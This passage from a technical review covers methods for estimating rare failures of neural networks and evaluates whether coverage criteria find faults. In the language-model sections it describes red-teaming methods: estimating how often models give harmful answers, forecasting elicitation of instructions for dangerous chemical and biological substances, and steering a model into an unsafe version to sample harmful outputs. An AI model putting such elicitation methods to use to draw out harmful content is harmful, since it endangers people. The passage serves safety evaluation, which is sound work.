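In 20 experiments with digit, driving and photograph networks, the method's variance was between 0.375 and 0.708 times that of random sampling. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, the method needs roughly half the labels for the same precision. The smallest gain was on a digit classifier with 98.7% accuracy, where it needed about 30% fewer labels. The advantage persisted when Li and colleagues darkened or partly covered the driving images, lowered the resolution of the photographs, or trained on swapped labels. Choosing 100 images took 8 seconds for a small digit classifier and 7 minutes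 for a large photograph network.

The paper treats the estimate as unbiased, but picking the best of 300 groups could introduce some bias. The measured errors would include that bias, so the practical gain is real either way. A bigger limitation is that the method was designed to measure ordinary accuracy, and halving the number of labels hardly helps when failures occur once in a million inputs.

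### Multilevel splitting

For rare failures, multilevel splitting replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. The method dates from 1951, and researchers have since used it to estimate the failure probability of self-driving policies, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). It requires a score that shows how close an input is to failure. In the example network the score is y, and suitable levels are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9:

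P(y > 0.9) = P(y > 0) × P(y > 0.5, given y > 0) × P(y > 0.75, given y > 0.5) × P(y > 0.9, given y > 0.75)

= 0.375 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.00375

None of the four factors is small, so a few hundred tests are enough to estimate each one. The difficulty is to draw random inputs that already exceed a given level. Webb and colleagues adapted a version of the method that does this and sets the levels automatically:

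1. **Draw a sample.** The method runs the network on N random inputs and sorts them by score.
2. **Set a level.** It picks the level that a fixed share of the inputs reach, such as the top 10%, and multiplies its running estimate by that share.
3. **Refill the sample.** It discards the inputs below the level and copies the rest until there are N again.
4. **Spread out the copies.** It moves each copy in many small random steps and rejects any step that would take it below the level.
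5. **Repeat.** It stops when the level reaches the failure limit, or when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

If each level keeps 10% of the inputs, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about nine levels. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per copy, so nine levels take about 90 million runs of the network. Simple random sampling would need 100 billion runs to produce 100 failures.

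One test of multilevel splitting used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network can fail and the other 328 cannot. Multilevel splitting found failures for all 172, in about three seconds per property, while simple random sampling with ten billion inputs missed 8 of them. Both methods estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. On a photograph classifier with about two million parameters, multilevel splitting gave estimates that agreed with those from random sampling and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of about an hour.

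Finding a failure proves that the network can fail, but an estimate of zero does not prove that it cannot. The estimate can also be biased, because copies of the same input are not independent until they have moved far enough apart. Webb and colleagues found that a higher share of survivors introduced more bias, and that images with more pixels needed more steps.

Splitting also relies on the score rising gradually towards the failures. Suppose the example network also failed on a tiny patch in its left triangle, where y is otherwise 0. The method would eliminate all the inputs around the patch at the first level, so it would find the patch only if one of the initial random inputs landed inside it.

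### Safe regions with a confidence bound

A failure probability does not show where the failures are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduces ε-ProVe, which maps the safe inputs with random tests. It splits the inputs into boxes, as branch and bound does, but tests random inputs from each box instead of using a proof. It labels a box safe if all n random inputs pass and unsafe if all fail. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests both halves, down to a minimum side length ε.

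The guarantee for one box is the formula for passed tests in a different notation. With confidence α, at least a share R of a safe box really is safe, where

α = 1 − Rⁿ

For α = 99.9% and R = 99.5%, this takes 1,379 tests. If the method returns many boxes, some are likely to be wrong by chance, so each needs a larger sample. For the claim to hold for m boxes at once, n must be at least

log(1 − α^(1/m)) / log(R)

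This grows slowly. For 10,000 boxes it is 3,216 tests per box, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 throughout.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share labelled safe | Comparison value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| second small test network | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (one million random tests) | 60.6 s |
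| ACAS Xu 2-1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (one million random tests) | 26.9 s |

Exact counting took more than three hours for each of the two small networks. In two other cases, ε-ProVe labelled the whole input space safe, and a formal verifier confirmed this.

A box can be labelled "safe" here even if the network fails on up to 0.5% of it. The example network fails on 0.375% of the unit square, so labelling the entire square safe would be consistent with the guarantee. In practice, 3,500 random tests would almost certainly include a failure, and the square would be split.

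Marzari and colleagues also prove that the method finds most of the safe area, but only if R is greater than 1 − ε^d, where d is the number of inputs. With R = 99.5%, every box must take up more than 0.5% of the input space, so there must be fewer than 200 boxes. All four runs in the table produced more than 200, so this second guarantee did not apply to them. The comparison values are better evidence that the maps were nearly complete.

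Simple random tests give a tighter estimate for someone who needs only the failure rate. On ACAS Xu 2-1, the estimate is about 0.75%, while ε-ProVe leaves 2.53% of the input space outside its safe boxes. But with ε-ProVe, developers also learn which inputs to avoid or retrain on.

### Rare outputs of language models

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models are used so widely that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, the chance of at least one such answer in a million queries is 63%.

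Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a model ranks a given target token first as the next token when its input is random. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. For each combination of model and input type, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to produce most targets even once.

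Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many inputs, so the measurements for the rarest tokens are uncertain by about half their value.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are common and corrects for the change:

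P(failure) = average of (original probability of x / new probability of x) × (1 if x fails, otherwise 0)

For the example network, a tester could draw both inputs from [0.9, 1], where 37.5% of inputs fail. That square has a probability of 0.01 under the original distribution, so each failure is weighted by 0.01, and the estimate is 0.375%. For language models, Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely. One of their methods adjusts each position in the text separately, and the other accounts for combinations of tokens.

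The other two methods don't need to find any input that produces the target. The better one records the model's internal values just before the output layer for n ordinary inputs. It splits each record into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This gives n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 real ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The other method is the simplest, and fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

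Both importance sampling methods beat the recombination method, which beat the bell curve method, which was barely better than a constant guess. The importance sampling method that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the one that considers combinations worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search for failures. If a model computed a secure hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but estimating the probability of that output would be easy.

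The ranking depends on how the comparison penalises errors. Wu and Hilton use the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those probabilities.

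Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that remains finite at zero and a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal values. When the penalty was about the same for overestimates and underestimates, their method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Recombination treats the two parts of each record as independent when they are only uncorrelated. A developer looking for catastrophic risks might prefer a method that overestimates, but one who has to investigate every alarm would not.

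These experiments concern single tokens and artificial text, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends importance sampling to whole harmful answers to a given query. The method alters the model's internal values to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version and reweights them. It can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 answers from the original model would contain a harmful one only about 5% of the time. Later, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that testers can observe only from outside, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses models that developers have trained further for a particular purpose.

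### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even when no test fails, because a query with a probability of 1% is more worrying than one at 0.0001%.

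The method models how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this linear relationship if the scores belong to one common family of distributions. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

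Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation reduces it by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error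 was a factor of about 50, which implies that some forecasts were very far off.

A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, although they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

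*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to systems other than language models. One advantage the paper identifies is that a forecast can be based on tests in which nothing has yet gone wrong, whereas importance sampling and multilevel splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

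## Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testers try to raise coverage because they expect test suites with higher coverage to find more faults. The early experiments on neuron coverage could not confirm this, because they compared test suites of different sizes or used searches that also looked for failures. Later studies controlled for these influences, and most found a weak link between coverage and fault detection, or none.

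The link between coverage and fault detection is uncertain even for ordinary programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied Java programs and found a low to moderate correlation between the two when they compared test suites of equal size (cited in Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*).

### What a fair comparison requires

Coverage should be compared between test suites of the same size, because almost any new input raises it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on a ResNet-20 network trained on CIFAR-10, where 5,000 ordinary images reached 58.53% k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron. Adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised coverage to 64.50%, and adding 5,000 adversarial examples instead raised it to 63.83%. The increase from the adversarial examples is therefore not evidence that coverage responds to errors.

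The failures used to evaluate a coverage criterion should include natural ones, meaning ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong. Adversarial examples are easy to produce in large numbers, but an attack can push neurons into unusual ranges that natural failures never reach. A criterion that responds to adversarial examples may therefore not respond to the errors users encounter.

Researchers also need to count distinct faults rather than failing inputs. Suppose the example network also failed on a small patch of inputs around (0.2, 0.5) because of a separate mistake. Test suite A has ten inputs with both coordinates above 0.99, and all ten fail because of the same fault. Test suite B has (1, 1), (0.2, 0.5) and eight inputs that pass, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.04, 0.14, ..., 0.74. Only two of B's inputs fail, but they expose two different faults. With ten sections per neuron, k-multisection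 coverage is 10% for A and 90% for B.

| Test suite | Coverage | Failing inputs | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 2 |

High coverage would look like a bad sign in a study that counted failing inputs, but a good sign in one that counted faults. Most of the negative evidence comes from counts of failing inputs, so counting faults instead could favour coverage.

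### Test suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues met the first requirement and part of the second. A later version of their study appeared in 2024 as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. They used nine networks for images, driving and speech. For each network and attack method, they built 500 test suites of equal size by mixing natural inputs and adversarial examples in random proportions. They then calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of failing inputs. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

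The table shows results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 tests per suite. The first four rows use well-known attacks, and the last row uses only natural inputs.

| Source of failures | Neuron | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation | Surprise (density version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| C&W | −0.25 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| BIM | −0.25 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
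| JSMA | −0.36 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| natural inputs only | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

On this network, suites with more adversarial examples had lower neuron and k-multisection coverage. Boundary and strong activation coverage looked useful only with FGSM, an attack that does not try to keep its changes small. Chen and colleagues suggest that FGSM therefore pushes more neurons outside their training range, sometimes with images that no longer make sense. Testing with FGSM alone would have led to a much more favourable conclusion.

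The correlation between k-multisection coverage and the share of adversarial examples was negative in 13 of the 29 combinations of network and attack, not significant in 9, weakly positive in 6 and at least moderate in only 1. Strong activation coverage did best among the criteria that count neurons, but reached a moderate correlation in only 5 combinations. In a smaller test of sign-sign coverage, with 200 test suites for one network, the correlation was −0.54.

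Surprise coverage, which measures how unfamiliar the test inputs are, did better. The density version had at least a moderate correlation with the share of adversarial examples on five of the nine networks. But the result depended on the upper limit for surprise, and there is no established rule for setting it. Chen and colleagues first set the limit at the highest value in the test data and then lowered it to exclude the top 10%. With FGSM, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on a digit classifier and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20, probably because most of the adversarial examples were above the lower limit, so suites with more of them had fewer inputs that counted toward coverage.

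With natural inputs only, none of the 61 combinations of network and criterion had even a moderate correlation. The correlation was not significant in 45 cases, weakly positive in 13 and negative in 3. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of natural errors. Their digit classifier was 98.68% accurate, so a suite of 1,000 random images contained 13 failures, give or take 4.

A shortage of errors cannot fully explain the result, because a network with 71.42% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, showed no positive correlation either. For that network, a random suite of 1,000 images contains about 286 failures on average, and about 95% of such suites would contain between 257 and 314. Their coverage presumably varies little too, and a real relationship is hard to detect when both quantities hardly vary. The experiment shows that coverage does not help to rank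 random test suites of natural inputs, but it did not test suites deliberately selected for high coverage.

### Why adversarial examples do not stand out

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offered an early explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a preliminary study with two datasets. They found adversarial examples throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. Chen and colleagues use this finding to explain their results. If a region contains both inputs that pass and inputs that fail, a test that reaches it can easily miss the failures. In the example network, the top tenth of h1's range is a useful unit because 75% of the inputs in it fail. The units of a large image classifier seem much more mixed.

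Li, Ma and colleagues also concluded that the failures that earlier work found were probably due more to the search for adversarial examples than to high coverage. DeepXplore, for example, found fewer disagreements between networks with its coverage term switched on.

### Unnatural inputs and lopsided outputs

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied this conflict in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing attacks to also raise neuron coverage. Tests with higher neuron coverage revealed fewer defects, had less natural-looking inputs, and produced predictions that were less evenly spread over the classes.

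Naturalness matters because an unnatural input may never occur in use, and people may not agree on its correct label. If a search distorts a photograph until the last unused neurons activate, a wrong answer may reveal little about how the network handles photographs from a real camera. Lopsided predictions are also a problem, because a test suite that makes a digit classifier answer "8" most of the time contains few tests of how the network arrives at its other answers.

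This evidence applies to searches that optimise neuron coverage directly. It does not rule out using coverage to choose among real photographs, which are natural whatever their coverage. A defender of coverage could also argue that rare inputs often look strange, so a strict standard of naturalness would exclude some conditions that testers most need to check.

### Counting faults instead of failing inputs

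Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, dealt with the third requirement. A fault in an ordinary program is a faulty piece of code, but a network has no faulty line to point to. They therefore grouped a network's failing inputs by similarity and treated each group as one fault, in four steps:

1. **Collect the failures.** They ran the network on its training and test images and kept every image that it misclassified.
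2. **Describe each image.** A separate network, VGG-16, converted the image into 512 numbers that represent features such as shapes and colours. They added the correct class and the predicted class.
3. **Compress the description.** A standard technique reduced these 514 numbers to fewer dimensions, because groups are hard to find when the data have many.
4. **Find dense groups.** A clustering algorithm marked regions with many similar failures as groups and discarded isolated failures as noise.

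| Network and data | Failures in training data | Failures in test data | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 8,055 | 1,215 | 85 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 5,636 | 1,157 | 141 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1,173 | 1,707 | 187 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 177 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 151 | 3,009 | 147 |

The MNIST network has more than three times as many failures as the 12-layer network but fewer than half as many estimated faults. Counting failures instead of faults would reverse their ranking. The MNIST network was only 87.85% accurate, compared with 98.68% for the LeNet-5 in Chen and colleagues' study, so it had many more natural failures to group.

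Aghababaeyan and colleagues then compared coverage with measures of how varied the inputs are. Their most successful measure, geometric diversity, also starts from the features that VGG-16 extracts. If V is a table with one row of features per image, the diversity of a test suite is

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and det is the determinant. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give G = 1, while two similar images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give G = 0.01. Duplicate images give zero, so the researchers removed duplicates first. The measure also fails if a suite has more images than features.

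They conclude that coverage is not correlated with faults in natural test suites but geometric diversity is, and that geometric diversity takes much less time to compute. Unlike neuron coverage, geometric diversity can be measured without accessing or running the network under test.

The comparison's design somewhat favours diversity, because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity measure and the groups of failures. Each group contains failures with similar features, so a suite whose images have very different features is likely to include failures from several groups. Coverage has no such advantage, because it is calculated from the neurons of the network under test. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that neither diversity nor coverage was correlated with the plain failure rate. They suspected that the many redundant failures hid the relationship.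 They may be right, but the case for diversity then depends on how well the groups represent faults.

### Coverage and robustness

Coverage could still be useful if tests that raise it make better training data. Dong, Liu and colleagues examined this with 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then made the other 75 by retraining each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack.

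They measured robustness, the ability to withstand small changes to an input, in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change relative to the input. For a simple network, one can calculate such a limit by finding the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in each layer and multiplying the results. The example network gives 2 × 2 = 4, so if neither input changes by more than 0.01, y changes by at most 0.04. (The true maximum is 0.02, because the calculation ignores which neurons are on.)

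Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation, also weak, was between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

This part of the study compared different networks on the same test images. It therefore does not show whether a better test suite finds more faults in one network. Coverage percentages also depend on a network's design, so a low correlation across 14 designs is unsurprising.

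Dong and colleagues tested whether sets of adversarial examples that raised coverage more also improved robustness more when networks were retrained on them. They found no correlation for any coverage criterion except top-k neuron coverage, for which larger increases were associated with smaller improvements in the CLEVER robustness score on CIFAR-10. Networks that kept more of their original accuracy after retraining tended to gain more robustness on CIFAR-10.

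One reason they suggest is that retraining can change every weight and produce what amounts to a new network, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug leaves the rest of the program alone. Results also differed between network designs, and one family, GoogLeNet, often showed the opposite correlations to the others. The study did not compare tests selected for high coverage with an equal number selected at random, so it does not settle whether coverage can help to choose training data.

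### Do newer criteria do better?

Defenders of coverage can reply that these studies mostly tested early criteria, which treat each neuron separately. Newer criteria measure the spread of a whole layer's outputs (NLC), the path of neurons behind a decision, or causal links between neurons. In the papers that proposed them, they did better than the older criteria in experiments that accounted for test suite size. For example, Xie and colleagues' path criteria responded to errors more consistently than the others.

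The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a criterion that compares neurons can register a combination that neuron coverage misses. But the researchers who propose a criterion choose the networks, settings and comparisons for its first test, so independent tests are stronger evidence.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for NLC and the causal criterion, using language models instead of image classifiers. Lei Ma, one of the researchers, also worked on *DeepGauge* and on path coverage, so the study does not come from outright opponents of the approach. The study leaves out path coverage because the relevance scores it uses are often impractical to calculate and do not suit models that generate text.

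The researchers start with 5,000 texts that a model classifies correctly and add either 5,000 adversarial examples or 5,000 texts with similar changes that do not alter the model's answer. In a task where the model judges whether two questions have the same meaning, changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. If the adversarial examples increase coverage more, the difference should therefore come from the errors, not from the size of the suite or the presence of typos.

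The table shows average results for models that generate text one word or word fragment at a time, as most chatbots do. A change of 0.01 is one percentage point, except for NLC, which is not a percentage. NLC+ is the version that ignores any test that would lower the score. The p-value is the probability that errors would show an advantage at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Criterion | Change from noisy texts | Change from errors | p-value |
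|---|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| boundary coverage | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.020 |
| strong activation coverage | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.019 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 | 0.248 |
| NLC+ | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.823 |
| causal coverage | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The causal criterion rose significantly more for errors than for noise in all three kinds of model, but the difference was never more than half a percentage point. NLC and NLC+ did not respond significantly to errors in any of the three.

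Ren and colleagues attribute the erratic results of NLC+ to the order of the tests, which can change the score of a test suite. In the example network, if the tests arrive in the order (1, 1), (1, 0), (0.2, 0.5), the first two give a score of 0.25. The third would lower the score, so NLC+ ignores that test and the score stays at 0.25. If (0.2, 0.5) arrives second, NLC+ keeps all three tests and the final score is 0.17.

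### Errors and noise in language models

Ren and colleagues report that, across all criteria and models, errors add only 0.32% more coverage than noise. Their results section also gives 0.28%, and the values in their table average 0.23 percentage points, but the difference is small in all three cases. In the table, noisy texts raised the scores by an average of 4.6 percentage points and errors raised them by 4.8, so about 95% of the increase occurred without any error. These averages are only a rough guide because they combine criteria with very different scales.

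The way the study measured neurons may have contributed to the small difference. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron produces an output for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole text, so an unusual response to one misspelled word could disappear in an average over 20 or 30 tokens. They also used no natural errors, so the result may not apply to ordinary texts that a model misunderstands.

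Coverage was better at detecting variety. The researchers compared three test suites: 5,000 different texts, 5,000 small variations of a few texts, and a larger set of such variations. They expected the varied texts to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of variations the lowest. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 classification configurations, each consisting of one model with one criterion and setting. With translation and summarisation included, it did so in 44 of 55 configurations (the total is 56 in the paper's text, but 55 in its tables). Most of the exceptions involved NLC or a neuron coverage threshold so low that coverage was already almost complete.

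In a similar test of how evenly a suite represents the classes, the expected order held in 30 of 33 configurations. With the Llama model, 2,500 texts from one class reached 31.3% boundary coverage. Adding 2,500 more from the same class raised it to 32.7%, while adding 2,500 from a different class instead raised it to 45.0%. The last two figures are the more informative comparison because both suites are the same size, and larger suites usually have higher coverage.

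These results support a limited use of coverage, which is identifying the less repetitive of two equal-sized test suites. But variety helps find faults only if the additional kinds of input include some that the model gets wrong, and this part of the experiment did not measure errors.

### Does guidance produce more failures?

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage can guide a fuzzer towards failures. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variations by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The guided versions of the fuzzer kept any variation that raised coverage and altered it further.

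| Guidance | Adversarial examples among 10,000 variations |
|---|---|
| none (random changes) | 1,589 |
| neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| all three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share of adversarial examples from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45%. That is 29% more adversarial examples, and it matches the increase of 4.56 percentage points reported in the abstract. The results do not support the 3.35% increase given in the introduction. Neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more adversarial examples than random changes, a difference that chance could easily explain.

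The gain from combining the criteria is too large to be chance, but it may not be due to coverage. The guided versions could alter the same text repeatedly, while the random baseline, as described, altered only the original texts. A text with several changes is more likely to cause an error, whether or not it was kept for its coverage. A fairer baseline would keep randomly chosen variations at the same rate and alter those further. Repeated changes can also alter a text's meaning, in which case a different answer is not necessarily wrong.

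Random changes would need about 2,870 more variations to produce as many adversarial examples as the combined guidance. The study gives a running time of 265 seconds for the guided version but none for the random one, so it does not show which finds more failures per minute.

### How narrow the evidence is

The six language models in the study are ALBERT (12 million parameters), BERT (110 million), RoBERTa (125 million), T5 (220 million), GPT-2 (1.5 billion) and Llama (7 billion). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Ren and colleagues found similar results for BERT, T5 and Llama, which suggests that size made little difference within this range.

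All six models are far behind current systems. The newest dates from 2023, and a version of Llama released in 2024 has 405 billion parameters, almost 58 times as many as the largest model in the study. The six models also did much simpler tasks, classifying, translating or summarising texts of at most 256 tokens, whereas leading systems in 2026 write software and carry out long series of actions with other programs. The results may not apply to such systems, and calculating coverage for them would take a lot of computing resources. For NLC, the number of values to store grows with the square of the number of neurons in a layer.

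The evidence on image classifiers is also narrow, since 64 of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed used MNIST. MNIST is convenient for experiments, but modern networks classify almost all of its digits correctly, so it is a poor source of natural failures. Chen and colleagues' network, for example, has an accuracy of 98.68% and misclassifies only 132 of the 10,000 standard test images. Researchers who use MNIST therefore have a strong incentive to turn to adversarial examples.

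### An experiment that could settle the question

Byun's comparison of selection methods came close to a suitable experiment, because it used each criterion to choose tests from the same pool. But it counted failing inputs and not faults. A better experiment could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect natural inputs.** Researchers would assemble a large pool of labelled inputs from real use and run several networks on it, including a recent language model.
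2. **Identify the faults.** They would group the failures by cause and check the groups by retraining. If the failures in a group share a cause, retraining on most of them should correct the rest. They could also plant some faults deliberately, for example by mislabelling one kind of training image.
3. **Fix the settings.** They would choose every threshold and number of sections in advance, since a change of settings can reverse the result.
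4. **Select the tests.** Each coverage criterion would select the same number of inputs from the pool, such as 1,000. Random choice, input diversity and the network's own uncertainty would each do the same.
5. **Count the faults.** They would repeat the selection many times and compare the number of different faults that each method finds, along with the computing time.

The features used to define the groups would have to come from a different model than those used to measure diversity. Otherwise diversity would have the same built-in advantage as before.

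The researchers should also report results separately for common and rare faults. A random suite of 1,000 tests has a 63% chance of triggering a fault that affects one input in 1,000, but less than a 10% chance of triggering one that affects one input in 10,000, so coverage has the most room to help with rare faults. Testers would have good reason to use coverage if suites selected for it found more rare faults than random and diverse suites of the same size, across several networks and tasks. Otherwise, they could get the same benefit from simpler methods that do not require access to a network's neurons.

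## Does either kind of number hold in unseen situations?

A test suite contains a tiny share of the inputs a network will receive, so almost every input in use is unseen. What the test results imply about such an input depends on where it comes from. It may be a new draw from the distribution the testers used, such as another photograph from the same car camera on the same roads. It may come from a shifted distribution, such as photographs taken after the car moves to another country. Or an adversary may choose it to make the network fail.

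Byun and colleagues similarly distinguish between generalisation, robustness to natural corruptions such as sensor noise, and robustness to adversaries. They say that testing for generalisation is like functional testing and that testing for adversarial robustness is like penetration testing. They also complain that many papers are unclear about which of these properties they test.

| Where the unseen input comes from | Coverage figure | Confidence bound | Guaranteed bound |
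|---|---|---|---|
| the tested distribution | sets no limit on failures | holds, at the stated confidence | holds |
| a shifted distribution | sets no limit on failures | holds only after a correction for the shift | holds only after a correction for the shift |
| an adversary | sets no limit on failures | sets no limit on failures | helps only if it rules out every failure within the adversary's reach |

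A coverage figure does not limit the failure probability, even for new inputs from the tested distribution, because its formula does not include the requirement. If the example network's output had to stay below 0.5 instead of 0.9, the failure probability would rise from 0.375% to 9.4%, but the coverage of every test suite would stay the same.

### How far a shift can raise the failure probability

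Suppose a network fails with probability p under the tested distribution, and no input becomes more than r times as likely under the new one. The new failure probability is then

sum over failing inputs of (new probability) ≤ sum over failing inputs of r × (old probability) = r·p

For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The limit r·p is the worst case, in which every failing input becomes r times as likely.

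The example network can reach this worst case. If both inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1] instead of [0, 1], they fall in a corner with an area of 0.01, so each point there is 100 times as likely as before. All the failures lie in this corner, so the failure probability rises from 0.375% to 37.5%. The old test suite's coverage figures stay the same because neither the tests nor the network has changed.

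Coverage does change if the tester measures it on the new inputs. With ten sections per neuron, a large random sample from the whole square reaches all 20 sections, while a sample from the corner reaches only 3, or 15%. The drop shows that the inputs have changed, but not that failures have become more common. Inputs from the opposite corner, [0, 0.1] × [0, 0.1], reach only 2 sections, and none of those inputs fail.

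The correction multiplies the number of passed tests needed for a given confidence bound by r. After 10,000 passed tests, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.03%. If r is 100, the limit rises to 3%, and bringing it back to 0.03% would take about a million passed tests. A guaranteed bound weakens by the same factor unless someone recalculates the probabilities of its boxes. In the corner, the example network's upper limit after five rounds of branch and bound rises from 0.88% to 88%.

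The main difficulty is finding r, because nobody can calculate how much more likely a particular photograph has become. If some new inputs were impossible under the tested distribution, r does not exist. If those inputs make up a share s of the new inputs, the limit becomes r·p + s. For example, if 2% of a car's photographs show snow and the tests included none, the failure probability could be 2 percentage points higher than r·p, however many tests the network passed. The derivation also assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, so it would not apply if a country changed the meaning of a road sign.

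### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A low failure probability offers no protection against an adversary who can submit any input, because the adversary needs only one that fails. In the shift bound, the adversary moves all the probability to a single point, and r has no upper limit.

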